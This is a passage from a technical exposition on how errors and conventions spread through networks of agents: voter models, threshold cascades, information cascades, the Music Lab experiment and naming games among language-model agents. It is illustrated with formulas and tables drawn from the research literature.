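In the voter model, hubs don't make a copying group riskier, provided that accuracy is unrelated to position. If each agent starts right with probability p wherever it sits, the expected starting value of ω for the right answer is p on any network. The group therefore ends all right with probability p and all wrong with probability 1-p. The outcome variance is the same in a ring as in a star, and the same as if everyone copied one agent. With p = 0.7, everyone ends up wrong in 30% of runs, whereas a majority vote before any copying would almost never be wrong.

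Topology does determine how much each agent's accuracy affects the group's. If the star's outer agents are right 70% of the time, the group is right in 80% of runs when the hub is right 90% of the time, and in 60% when the hub is right 50% of the time. In the ring, one agent that differed this much from the rest would change the group's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

Topology also determines how long an operator has before the starting opinions are lost. Two agents hold the same answer once their backward paths have merged, so the average correlation between agents at any time is the share of pairs whose paths have merged by then. The table gives the result for agents whose starting answers are independent and right 70% of the time.

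| Network of 101 agents | Correlation after 10 rounds | Standard deviation of the share right after 10 rounds | Chance that all end wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ring | 0.06 | 12 points | 30% |
| complete network | 0.18 | 20 points | 30% |
| star | above 0.99 | 46 points | 30% |

These results depend on proportional copying, in which the chance of adopting an answer equals its share among the agent's neighbours. Redner reviews rules that break this condition in groups where any agent can meet any other. In one, three random agents meet and all adopt the majority view among them. Starting from 101 agents that are right 70% of the time, his formula implies a wrong consensus in about one run in 700. In another, an agent consults up to two others and switches if either disagrees with it. That group stays near an even split for a time that grows exponentially with its size, and each side is about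 equally likely to win. The copying rule can therefore affect accuracy much more than the network does.

### Committed agents and private signals

The group settles unanimously on a randomly chosen answer only if every agent is willing to copy. A committed agent never copies and always states the same answer. If there is only one committed agent and it is wrong, everyone ends up wrong, whatever the others believed at the start. If some agents are committed to the right answer and others to the wrong one, the group never reaches agreement, and the share of agents that is right keeps fluctuating. Experiments with language models have used committed agents to overturn established conventions.

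Suppose α agents are committed to the right answer and β to the wrong one, while n free agents copy anyone with equal probability. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, find the long-run distribution of the number of free agents who are right by balancing the rates at which that number rises and falls. It rises from k to k+1 at a rate proportional to (n-k)(k+α), and falls from k+1 to k at a rate proportional to (k+1)(n-k-1+β). If α and β are both 1, the two rates are equal for every k, so every split of the free agents, from all wrong to all right, is equally likely.

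For other values, Braha and de Aguiar (2024), in *Emergence of Collective Accuracy in Socially Connected Networks*, prove that in large groups the share right, v, follows a beta distribution, with density proportional to v^(α-1) × (1-v)^(β-1). Its shape depends on α and β:

- If both are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, so most runs are near one of the two extremes.
- If both are above 1, it has a single peak between the extremes.
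- If α is above 1 and β below 1, it rises towards "all right", and in the opposite case towards "all wrong".

α and β can be below 1 because they can measure the strength of any outside influence. For example, agents might sometimes ignore their neighbours and solve the problem themselves, with a 70% chance of getting it right. If they do this in a share ε of updates, α + β equals (n-1)ε/(1-ε), and α is 70% of that. The table shows the effect on 101 such agents in a complete network.

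| Updates that use a fresh private signal | α and β | Shape | Standard deviation of the share right | Majority wrong | At most 10 agents right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 and 0 | all-or-nothing | 46 points | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.07 and 0.03 | U-shaped | 44 points | 30% | 26% |
| 1% | 0.7 and 0.3 | U-shaped | 33 points | 27% | 8% |
| 9% | 7 and 3 | single peak | 14 points | 10% | 0.002% |
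| 50% | 70 and 30 | single peak | 6 points | 0.2% | negligible |

A modest amount of independent work nearly eliminates runs where almost everyone is wrong, but the majority is still wrong fairly often. The correlation between two agents is 1/(α+β+1), so with α + β = 10, a group of any size is worth at most 11 independent opinions.

The effect of adding agents depends on where the outside influence comes from. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, 2007) found that when each side has the same number of committed agents, the spread of outcomes depends on how many committed agents there are, not on their share of the group. With ten committed agents, a group of a million is therefore about as variable as a group of a thousand. If every agent uses private signals at a fixed rate, however, α + β grows with the group, and the distribution of outcomes always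 has a single peak once the group is large enough.

In their 2024 paper, Braha and de Aguiar present these results as evidence that social influence can improve group performance, because the majority is right more often than any single agent. But a single agent is a weak benchmark. With α = 7 and β = 3, one agent is right 70% of the time and the majority of 101 agents about 90%, but the majority would almost never be wrong if the same agents consulted only the committed agents. Braha and de Aguiar compare majorities with and without copying in their 2026 paper. They prove that copying lowers the majority's accuracy in the complete network whenever the committed agents favour the right answer, and they find the same in simulations of random, heavy-tailed, ring and small-world networks.

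### Which features of the network matter

Once agents use private signals, topology affects the outcome variance again. Two agents' opinions are correlated only if their backward paths merge before either path reaches a private signal, and hubs make paths merge sooner. If 9% of updates use private signals, each agent is right 70% of the time on any network, but the standard deviation of the share of agents who are right is about 10 percentage points in the ring, 14 in the complete network and 39 in the star.

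The effective number of opinions roughly replaces n in the formula for α + β, except in networks such as the ring, where influence stays local. Peralta, Carro and San Miguel (2018), in *Analytical and numerical study of the non-linear noisy voter model*, similarly describe networks with more unequal degrees as having a smaller effective size. *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (2018) reports that, as a result, it takes more independent behaviour to turn two peaks into one when degrees are more unequal.

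The average degree matters when the same outside sources reach every agent. Braha and de Aguiar calculate that a random network where each agent has d neighbours on average effectively multiplies α and β by (n-1)/d, because agents with fewer neighbours are more likely to copy a source. For 101 agents with about six neighbours each, the factor is about 17. With one source on each side, the distribution would then have a single peak, whereas in a complete network it would be flat.

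More independence can make a group less accurate, because agents can also depart from copying by adopting the opposite of what they hear. With α = 7 and β = 3 in a complete network of 101 free agents, doing this in 5% of updates cuts individual accuracy from 70% to 59% and roughly doubles the rate of wrong majorities, to about 21%. As the group grows, the share of agents who are right approaches one half, and the majority becomes no more accurate than a coin flip. Outcome variance is then very low, but the group has lost nearly all of the information its sources provide.

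## Threshold cascades: most shocks die out, a few spread everywhere

In the voter model, a single neighbour can change an agent's answer. Many agents are harder to move, and switch only when enough of the agents they listen to have switched. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied what this rule does to a network. Every agent starts in state 0, and then one agent or a small group, the seed, changes to state 1. Any other agent switches as soon as the share of its neighbours in state 1 reaches its threshold, φ, and it never switches back. State 1 could be a new product, a riot or a mistaken belief. People may follow such a rule because an option is worth more when others choose it, or because they know little themselves. (Herding, in which people infer private information from earlier choices, is a related mechanism.)

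Suppose each of 101 agents has a threshold of 18%, and one agent picked at random switches:

- In a ring, the seed is half of each neighbour's neighbourhood, so both neighbours switch, then their neighbours, and so on until everyone has switched.
- In a complete network, the seed is only 1% of everyone's neighbourhood, and nobody follows.
- In a star, the centre ignores a single outer agent. But if the centre is the seed, it is every outer agent's only neighbour, and all of them switch.

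The ring was one of the safest networks for averaging opinions, but it is the most fragile of the three for threshold cascades. In the star, the shock doesn't spread in 100 of 101 runs, and every agent switches in the other. The average is about two switched agents per run, although no run ends with that number.

### Vulnerable agents and the cascade window

An agent is vulnerable if one switched neighbour is enough to switch it. For an agent with k neighbours, this means 1/k must be at least the threshold φ. At a threshold of 0.18, agents with up to five neighbours are vulnerable, because 1/5 is 0.20 and 1/6 is 0.17. Watts calls the others stable. In a large, sparse random network, hardly any agent has two neighbours in a small seed, so a cascade must first spread through vulnerable agents.

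Whether it keeps going depends on the branching number, the average number of new agents exposed for each agent exposed before:

branching number = sum over k of (k × pk / z) × vk × (k-1)

Here pk is the share of agents with k links and z is the mean degree.

- k × pk / z is the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent with k links. Well-connected agents are at the end of more links, so a spreading cascade meets them more often.
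- vk is the probability that such an agent is vulnerable. If all agents have the same threshold, it is 1 for degrees up to 1/φ and 0 above that.
- k-1 is the number of links along which the agent can expose others, leaving out the link through which it was itself exposed.

If the branching number is above 1, a single seed has some chance of starting a global cascade, which reaches a sizeable share of the network however large the network is. If it is below 1, cascades from a single seed stay small. Watts derived this condition with an approximation from physics, and *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (Lelarge, 2010) proved it for large random networks.

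In a random network, the degrees follow the Poisson distribution, pk = e^(-z) × z^k / k!. The factor k(k-1) cancels against the factorial, so k(k-1)pk/z equals z times the share of agents with k-2 links. With a threshold of 0.18, k runs from 2 to 5 and k-2 from 0 to 3. Hence:

branching number = z × (probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is at most 3)

As links are added, the first factor grows, and the second shrinks because fewer agents remain vulnerable. The table applies the formula to a very large network.

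| Mean degree z | Branching number | Chance that a random seed starts a global cascade | Share of agents it then reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.03 | 6% | under 10% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 87% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.33 | 70% | over 99% |
| 5.5 | 1.11 | 38% | over 99% |
| 5.7 | 1.03 | 11% | over 99% |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0 | no global cascade |

The branching number exceeds 1 when the mean degree is between about 1.02 and 5.76, a range called the cascade window. Below this range, the network is too fragmented for a shock to spread far. Above it, a cascade soon reaches agents with too many neighbours to switch when only one of them does.

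The third column is the chance that at least one of the seed's neighbours belongs to the giant cluster of linked vulnerable agents that exists inside the window. In Watts's simulations with 10,000 agents, this chance closely matched how often global cascades occurred. The size of those cascades depended on the connectivity of the whole network, probably because once the vulnerable cluster has switched, stable agents see several switched neighbours at once and follow.

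### A safe record near the upper edge

As the mean degree rises from 5 to 5.7, global cascades become much rarer but no smaller. The distribution of cascade sizes is therefore bimodal, since nearly all shocks stay small and a few spread throughout the network. At a mean degree of 5.7, an average of about 11% of agents switch, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, but hardly any run ends near 11%. At the lower edge, Watts found that cascade sizes instead follow a power law, with many intermediate sizes.

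In one set of simulations near the upper edge, with 1,000 agents and a mean degree of 6.14, Watts recorded one global cascade in 1,000 trials. The shock that triggered it was indistinguishable beforehand from the harmless ones.

In such a system, a long record without a global cascade is a poor guide to the next shock. If each shock has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a global cascade, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 shocks will cause none. After 1,000 shocks without one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance per shock is still about three in 1,000. The record also applies only to the network that produced it. In a very large network, lowering the mean degree from 5.75 to 5.7 removes less than 1% of the links but raises the chance of a global cascade from about 3% to 11%.

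Watts writes that a system near the upper edge will generally look the same as a highly stable one. The sizes of small cascades can help distinguish them. The branching formula predicts that a random shock switches about 2 agents on average, counting the seed, when the mean degree is 8, and about 19 when it is 6. An operator will therefore learn more by recording how far each small error spreads than by counting only disasters.

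The upper edge of the window is sharp only in an infinite network. At a threshold of 0.18, the branching number for Watts's mean degree of 6.14 is about 0.85, which should rule out global cascades. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports that at some settings outside the predicted window, perhaps 1% of attempts switched an entire network of 10,000 agents. Small cascades can combine when two of them reach the same stable agent, switch it together and spread to new parts of the network.

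For the same reason, several simultaneous shocks can spread widely when a single shock would die out. Lelarge shows that, outside the window, separate cascades merge and overcome the well-connected agents once the share of seeds exceeds a minimum. At a mean degree of 6, this minimum is only about one agent in 6,000, according to the standard equations for large networks. A network can therefore be safe from any single error and still fail when a common fault affects a few agents in different places.

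A cascade's outcome is more predictable when it starts from many agents. Como, Rossi and Fagnani (2018) prove in *Threshold models of cascades in large-scale networks* that when a fixed share of agents starts in state 1, the spread follows nearly the same curve on almost all large networks with the same degrees and thresholds. Outcome variance is large when the result depends on what happens to a few early agents.

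Even very large systems can have two likely outcomes. In *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks*, Burkholz, Herrmann and Schweitzer (2018) gave every agent in a complete network a random threshold and let those with thresholds below zero fail at the start. Even with 10 million agents, the distribution of cascade sizes had two peaks, so the average size described neither well. A system can also have more than two outcomes. In simulations on networks of a million agents, *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (2025) found that cascades started by a single agent could reach either of two large sizes. The usual averaged theory gave only the larger one.

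### Hubs as barriers and as triggers

The effect of hubs is clearest when two networks have the same mean degree, so the table compares a random network with a heavy-tailed one, both with a mean degree of 4 and a threshold of 0.18. In the heavy-tailed network, every agent has at least two links, and the share with k links is 12/(k(k+1)(k+2)). This distribution arises when each new agent links to two existing agents, favouring well-connected ones.

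| | Random network | Heavy-tailed network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that are vulnerable | 79% | 86% |
| Links that lead to a vulnerable agent | 63% | 57% |
| Branching number | 1.73 | 1.14 |
| Chance of a global cascade from a random seed | 87% | 44% |
| Chance from a seed with 2 links | 75% | 30% |
| Chance from a seed with 20 links | nearly 100% | 97% |

The heavy-tailed network has more vulnerable agents but a lower branching number. Watts explains that agents who are vulnerable because they have few neighbours can also influence only a few others. Hubs could influence many agents, but one neighbour cannot switch them. Heavy tails therefore shrink the range of parameters in which a random seed can start a global cascade. Lelarge calculates that such cascades are impossible in random networks if the threshold is above 1/4, whatever the mean degree. In pure power-law networks, the limit is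 1/9.

A hub is much more dangerous as the seed, because it exposes many agents at once. Watts estimates that, near the edges of the window, a seed's chance of starting a global cascade is proportional to its degree, so an agent with 50 times the average number of links is about 50 times as likely to start one as an average agent. A safety test that injects errors into randomly chosen agents will mostly miss this risk, because few of them will be hubs.

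In *Compounding Vulnerability*, Cachero (2026) used simulations to test whether hubs act as barriers to cascades. The networks had 2,000 agents and nearly the same heavy-tailed degree distribution as in the table. The threshold was 0.22, which puts the branching number at about 0.85. None of 1,000 random seeds started a cascade that reached more than 10% of agents. After Cachero deleted the best-connected tenth of agents, 377 of 1,000 did.

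A second experiment kept every link and made the hubs switch after a single neighbour did. The average cascade then reached 97% of agents, compared with 19% when the hubs were deleted and 0.3% in the original network. The hubs had limited cascades because they switched only after several neighbours had, and once they switched easily, their links spread cascades further. By the same logic, a coordinating agent blocks errors if it waits for several reports before acting, but amplifies them if it acts on any one report. However, at a threshold of 0.10, where cascades were already common, deleting the hubs cut the average cascade from 90% of agents to 43%.

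The danger of a failing hub also depends on how its neighbours respond. Burkholz and colleagues simulated stars of 50 agents with random thresholds. When agents reacted to the share of their neighbours that had failed, the distribution of cascade sizes had two peaks, one for runs where the centre survived and one for runs where it failed. In another version, each failing agent divided a fixed load equally among its neighbours. The centre usually failed, but each outer agent received only 1/49 of the centre's load, and the second peak disappeared.

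### When one contact is enough

Diseases spread by simple contagion, which *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* defines as contagion in which every contact has the same independent chance of passing on the infection. In a complex contagion, such as Watts's model, the chance depends on how many exposures an agent has had.

If each link transmits with probability β, the vulnerability factor vk in the branching formula becomes β for every agent, whatever its degree:

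branching number = β × (mean squared degree - mean degree) / mean degree

Hubs are now as easy to infect as any other agent, and each contributes to the formula roughly in proportion to the square of its degree. In a random network, the formula reduces to β × z, so with a mean degree z of 4, the contagion can spread widely if β is above 25%. In a heavy-tailed network with a degree exponent of 2.5, the mean squared degree grows as the cube root of the number of agents, so the transmission probability needed for wide spread falls tenfold for every thousandfold increase in agents.

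In an infinite network of this kind, the spreading threshold is zero. In *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2015) caution that some threshold remains in practice, because real networks are finite and nobody can have unlimited contacts. They also review proofs for contagions that agents can catch again after recovering. Such contagions can persist at any positive transmission rate in sufficiently large power-law networks, even when the exponent is high enough to keep the mean squared degree finite.

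The same change to a network can therefore have opposite effects on the two kinds of contagion. In Cachero's heavy-tailed networks, a one-contact contagion needed a transmission probability of about 17% to spread widely. Deleting the hubs raised this to 78% but made the network vulnerable to threshold cascades that it had previously resisted. An operator needs to know which rule the agents follow before removing a hub. One way to find out is to fit error-spread models to agent software, as some researchers have done.

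### When thresholds differ

The upper edge of the cascade window depends on every agent having nearly the same threshold. Watts found that more varied thresholds enlarged the window. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, October 2026) works out how varied thresholds and varied degrees combine.

If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.36, their mean is still 0.18, and an agent with k links has about a 2.78/k chance of having a threshold below 1/k. An agent with twice as many links is half as likely to be vulnerable, but it exposes about twice as many others if it switches, so the two effects cancel. The branching number approaches 2.78 as links are added, whatever the degree distribution, so extra links no longer make the group safe. In a random network with a mean degree of 6, the branching number is already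 2.3, compared with 0.91 when every threshold is exactly 0.18.

More generally, suppose the share of agents with thresholds below a small value x is proportional to x^α. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal show that in densely linked random networks, the branching number is proportional to z^(1-α). Extra links therefore make cascades easier when α is below 1, because very low thresholds are common, but eventually suppress them when α is above 1, because such thresholds are rare.

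They find a second boundary, at α = αd + 2, in a family of networks where the parameter αd controls how quickly agents with few links disappear as the mean degree z rises. When α is between 1 and this boundary, the scarcity of low thresholds determines how fast the branching number falls. Above the boundary, the scarcity of agents with few links determines the rate, and the branching number falls as z^-(αd+1). Cascades are suppressed on both sides of the boundary, but for different reasons. Both boundaries describe the limit of very many links, so they do not rule out a cascade window at moderate mean degrees.

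The boundary at α = 1 also appears in groups where everyone observes everyone. In *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, Fontanari (2026) studies groups in which the share of thresholds below x is exactly x^α. In an infinitely large group, one instigator brings in everybody if α is below 1 and almost nobody if it is above 1. In a finite group, the outcome varies between runs. The exact solution implies that in a group of 100 with α = 1, nobody follows the instigator in 37% of runs and everybody does in 1%.

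*Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) corrects the earlier estimate of how rare large cascades are when α is above 1. Their probability falls exponentially with group size, but this can happen slowly. At α = 1.1, the exponential factor for a cascade that reaches half the group is about 0.6 in a group of 100 and 0.01 in a group of 1,000. Small groups can therefore have large cascades that would not occur in the theory for infinitely large groups.

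Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal assume that thresholds are unrelated to degree and that an agent's neighbours are rarely linked to one another. Either assumption could fail in a team of AI agents, where a coordinator may have different instructions from the workers and the workers may all read one another's messages. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal also stress that a branching number above 1 shows only that a tiny seed can start a global cascade, not how likely a particular seed is to do so, how large the cascade will be, or what effect a larger seed would have. When every agent has a threshold of 0.18, the branching number is 1.03 at mean degrees of both 1.05 and 5.7, but a global cascade reaches less than a tenth of the agents at the lower mean degree and nearly all of them at the higher.

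## Deciding in sequence: information cascades and the Music Lab experiment

Agents in a threshold cascade copy their neighbours by a fixed rule. Agents who weigh all their evidence correctly can also end up copying one another, and often copy a mistake. Abhijit Banerjee showed this in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In both models, agents decide one after another, and each sees what earlier agents chose but not their reasons. An information cascade begins when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own evidence.

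### How a cascade starts

Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability. Each agent privately receives a signal that points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the other signals. An agent tosses a coin to choose when its evidence is evenly balanced.

- Agent 1 has only its own signal and follows it.
- Agent 2 can infer agent 1's signal from its choice. If agent 2's signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel and it tosses a coin.
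- If the first two agents chose differently, their choices cancel, and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1. If both chose A, agent 3 chooses A whatever its own signal.

Agent 3 ignores a private signal for B because the first two agents' choices of A outweigh it. If A is right, the first two agents both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.595. If B is right, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195. The two choices therefore favour A by about 3 to 1, while a private signal for B favours B by only 7 to 3. Since agent 3 would choose A whatever its signal, its choice gives agent 4 no new information. Agent 4 faces the same decision and also chooses A, as does everyone after it.

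Each pair of agents thus starts a right cascade with probability 59.5% and a wrong one with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases, no cascade starts and the next pair faces the same probabilities. The group eventually settles on the right answer with probability 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3%, and on the wrong one with probability 24.7%. The chance that no cascade has started after ten agents is 0.04%. In general, if each signal is right with probability p, the chance of a right cascade is p(1+p) / [2(1-p+p²)].

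A group of a million agents has the same 25% risk of a wrong consensus as a group of twenty. Blind copying in the voter model led to a wrong consensus in 30% of runs, so perfect reasoning lowers the risk by only about five percentage points. Each agent is still right to follow the others, because doing so raises its own accuracy from 70% to 75%. But later agents are worse off, because they never learn what the followers' signals were.

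### What agents reveal to one another

If agents could see earlier signals as well as choices, the evidence would keep accumulating and late agents would almost always be right. In the review *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) also examine a compromise in which the truth is 0 or 1, but agents can give graded answers in between and are penalized by the squared distance from the truth. When signals are right 70% of the time and only three answers are possible (0, ½ and 1), the first agent minimizes its expected penalty by choosing ½ whatever its signal. Every later agent does the same, so the typical error is 0.5. With five possible answers, the first agent's choice reveals its signal, and the eventual error falls below 0.2. But if signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 possible answers are no better than three.

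In Banerjee's model, cascades occur even though agents can choose any number between 0 and 1. Only the correct number earns anything, and an earlier agent's choice has some chance of being correct, so agents copy it exactly instead of adjusting it towards their own evidence.

The order of decisions matters too. If the first agent is known to be right 71% of the time and the others 70%, all the others defer to it. The group is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when every agent is right 70% of the time. A public report that is 71% accurate, released before anyone decides, has the same effect. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention voting in reverse order of seniority as a safeguard. Judges in the ancient Hebrew high court did this, and some courts still use a similar order.

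Another remedy is to hide the early choices. If the first 11 agents decide without seeing one another's answers, and later agents see all of them, the chance of a wrong consensus falls from 25% to about 7%. With 21 agents deciding independently first, it falls to about 2%. Slight overconfidence also helps. If every agent with balanced evidence follows its own signal instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade falls to about 16%, because agent 2's choice always reveals its signal.

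### Why denser networks mislead naive learners

These agents know that followers add no evidence, but people often overlook this. Dasaratha and He (2020), in *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, study agents that treat every choice they observe as if it rested on private evidence alone. Each choice reveals exactly how confident the agent is, so agents who understood the network could learn the truth, but the naive agents fail to because they count the same evidence repeatedly.

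The strength of evidence can be measured by the logarithm of the odds, which adds up when independent pieces of evidence combine. Call the agents' private evidence s1, s2 and so on, and suppose everyone sees all earlier reports:

- Agent 1 reports s1.
- Agent 2 adds its own evidence and reports s1 + s2.
- Agent 3 adds both reports to its own evidence, which gives 2s1 + s2 + s3.
- Agent 4 adds all three reports to its own, which gives 4s1 + 2s2 + s3 + s4.

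Agent 1's evidence makes up half of the total weight, however many agents follow. In general, an early agent's influence on a later one is proportional to the number of network paths between them. Early agents have more influence because later agents hear them both directly and through many intermediaries.

Now suppose each agent multiplies every earlier report by a weight q between 0 and 1. This weight stands in for link density, so q = 0.1 roughly represents a network in which each agent sees a random tenth of its predecessors. The first agent's influence weight settles at q/(1+q), and each subsequent agent's is smaller by a factor of 1+q. Summing the squares of these weights gives an effective number of opinions of (q+2)/q, even in an infinitely large group. If the signals follow a normal distribution with mean +1 or -1, depending on the truth, and standard deviation σ, Dasaratha and He's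 formula is:

probability of a wrong consensus = Φ(-(1/σ) × √((q+2)/q))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses the σ for which one signal alone is right 70% of the time.

| Weight q on each earlier report | First agent's influence weight | Effective number of opinions | Chance of a wrong consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 | 12% |
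| 0.25 | 20% | 9 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 21 | 0.8% |

The complete network is the worst in this table, although it was one of the best for averaging opinions. Every extra link here adds to an agent's total attention, whereas DeGroot agents divide one unit of attention among their sources. Dasaratha and He prove that some early agent keeps a lasting influence whenever all but finitely many agents each have total attention that exceeds 1 by some fixed margin.

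Sparse networks improve accuracy only later in the sequence. In the example, agents 2 to 7 are less accurate with q = 0.1 than with q = 1, but every agent from the eighth onwards is more accurate. If q = 0, no agent learns from any other and the group never agrees.

Separating a group into two communities also lowers the chance of a wrong consensus, because early errors take longer to spread. This holds when total attention stays the same and links are moved from between the communities to within them. However, if agents reveal only a yes-or-no choice, the two communities can disagree forever, even when the number of choices each agent sees from the other community keeps growing.

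Dasaratha and He found some support for the theory in a companion experiment, where observing others improved people's accuracy twice as much in sparse networks as in dense ones. How naive people are seems to depend on the setting. An early version of their paper (Dasaratha and He, 2017) describes an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which correct reasoning was 14 times as common as naive reasoning when participants saw all earlier choices. When participants acted in sets of four and saw only the choices of earlier sets, naive reasoning was 1.5 times as common as correct reasoning. The formula may therefore overstate the risk in a simple queue, where people can more easily work out who copied whom.

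### Eight copies of one music market

Each market has only one history, so historical data cannot show how differently the market might have turned out. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories of the same market in the Music Lab experiment, which they describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and download it.

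A fifth of the participants chose without seeing other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", with about 700 people in each, and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every download count started at zero and the researchers assigned people at random, so the worlds differed only by chance and by what participants did with the information.

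The researchers varied the prominence of the download counts. Songs appeared in a grid in random order in the first experiment, and in a single column sorted by popularity in the second. Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that a participant in the first experiment had about a 20% chance of listening to the current most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the second, these figures were almost 50% and about 5%.

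Salganik and colleagues measured inequality within each world with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal market shares and approaches 1 if one song has nearly all the downloads. The coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. Among the second experiment's independent participants, it was 0.19.

They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds, taken over all pairs of worlds and all songs. This is a form of outcome variance that uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. For a fair comparison, they repeatedly split the independent participants into two halves and measured the difference between the halves. Unpredictability was significantly higher with social influence than without it in both experiments. It was about 50% higher in the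 second experiment than in the first, but this evidence is weaker (p ≈ 0.06). The sorted column also placed popular songs at the top of the page, so some of the increase may reflect convenience instead of trust in other people's judgment.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its market share among the independent participants. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. They call this reminiscent of information cascades but not identical to them. Participants had to listen to a song before downloading it, so they always had some evidence of their own, and because their tastes differed, there was no single right answer to find.

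Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants. Those who saw download counts listened to about seven songs each, compared with 3.5 before. Unpredictability seemed to fall, although there were only two social worlds to compare. Salganik and Watts suspect that wider listening kept appealing songs from going unnoticed, which would fit the voter-model result that private signals make extreme outcomes rarer.

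A later experiment, reported in *Leading the Herd astray*, tested whether false popularity could sustain itself. The researchers inverted the true popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered, so the market as a whole did not stay inverted. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. If enough people resist the majority and choose the better option, their choices give later people a reason to do the same.

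### When a cascade can be reversed

In the basic cascade model, the evidence for the group's choice stays at about 3 to 1 however many agents follow it. A public report in favour of B can therefore disrupt a cascade on A, even if such reports are right only 57% of the time. The report and a private signal for B together just outweigh the evidence for A, so the next agent follows its own signal instead of copying the group. Agents also return to their own signals if they think there is an 11% chance that the right answer has changed since the cascade began, whether or not it has.

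Disrupting a cascade only restarts the learning, and the group may return to the same mistake. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how repeated public reports affect 1,000 agents whose private signals are right 75% of the time. Each report was as accurate as a private signal. The chance of ending in a correct cascade was 81% without reports, 86% with an average of one report, and 98% with ten.

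A well-informed latecomer can also disrupt a cascade. In the example with 70% signals, any agent that is right more than about 75% of the time will follow its own signal, and others can learn from its choice if they know how accurate it is. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the 2021 review that if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, the group is certain to settle on the right answer eventually. But very strong signals may be so rare that the delay in reaching that answer is indistinguishable from a permanent mistake.

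Weak evidence can reverse a cascade only if the cascade itself rests on weak evidence and later agents realise this. If everyone is following a first agent that is right 95% of the time, a contrary public report must be at least about 89% reliable for the next agent to consult its own signal. Naive agents are even harder to persuade. An agent that mistakes ten identical choices for ten independent signals puts the odds that the choice is right at nearly 5,000 to 1.

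The contrary evidence must also become public. In a wrong cascade, about 70% of the followers have private signals that contradict their choices, but nobody else can see those signals. An operator who asks agents only for their answers will therefore see unanimous support. Asking each agent to record its own evidence before it sees any other answers could reveal the mistake.

New evidence may not be enough to change a collective choice if agents benefit directly from making the same choice. In Arthur's market, early chance events decide which technology wins, because each adopter makes a technology more useful to the next. Suppose every earlier adopter adds one dollar to a technology's value. If one technology leads by 10 adopters, a customer will choose its rival only if the rival has other advantages worth more than 10 dollars. If the lead is 1,000 adopters, those advantages must be worth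 more than 1,000 dollars. Customers may all know that the rival would have been better and still have good reason not to switch. Chains of AI agents can face a similar problem when later work builds on an early error, which makes the error harder to correct.

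## Shared conventions in populations of language-model agents

Agents that work together often need a common convention, such as a file format or a name for a shared resource. Which option they choose may matter little, as long as they all choose the same one. Researchers study how conventions form with the naming game, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to pick the same word. Simulations of the game take little enough compute that researchers can repeat them thousands of times and directly measure outcome variance among language-model agents.

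### The naming game

In the classical naming game, each agent keeps a list of words for some object. At each step, a speaker says a random word from its list to a listener. If the listener already has the word, both delete all their other words; otherwise, the listener adds it. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the number of interactions needed for agreement grows as n^1.5 in a group of n agents where anyone can meet anyone, so each agent needs about √n of them.

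Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for language models. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a fixed list at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions but does not mention a wider group, so the agents have no instruction to seek general agreement. Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters nevertheless agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. (A round is n interactions.)

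Groups could favor one letter even when single agents showed no preference. With only Q and M to choose from, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 picked each about half the time in their first interaction. In the second, they nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. A bias appeared in the third. After two failures, agents that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. This bias made groups more likely to settle on M, and testing a single agent without any history would have missed it.

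### Larger groups are more predictable

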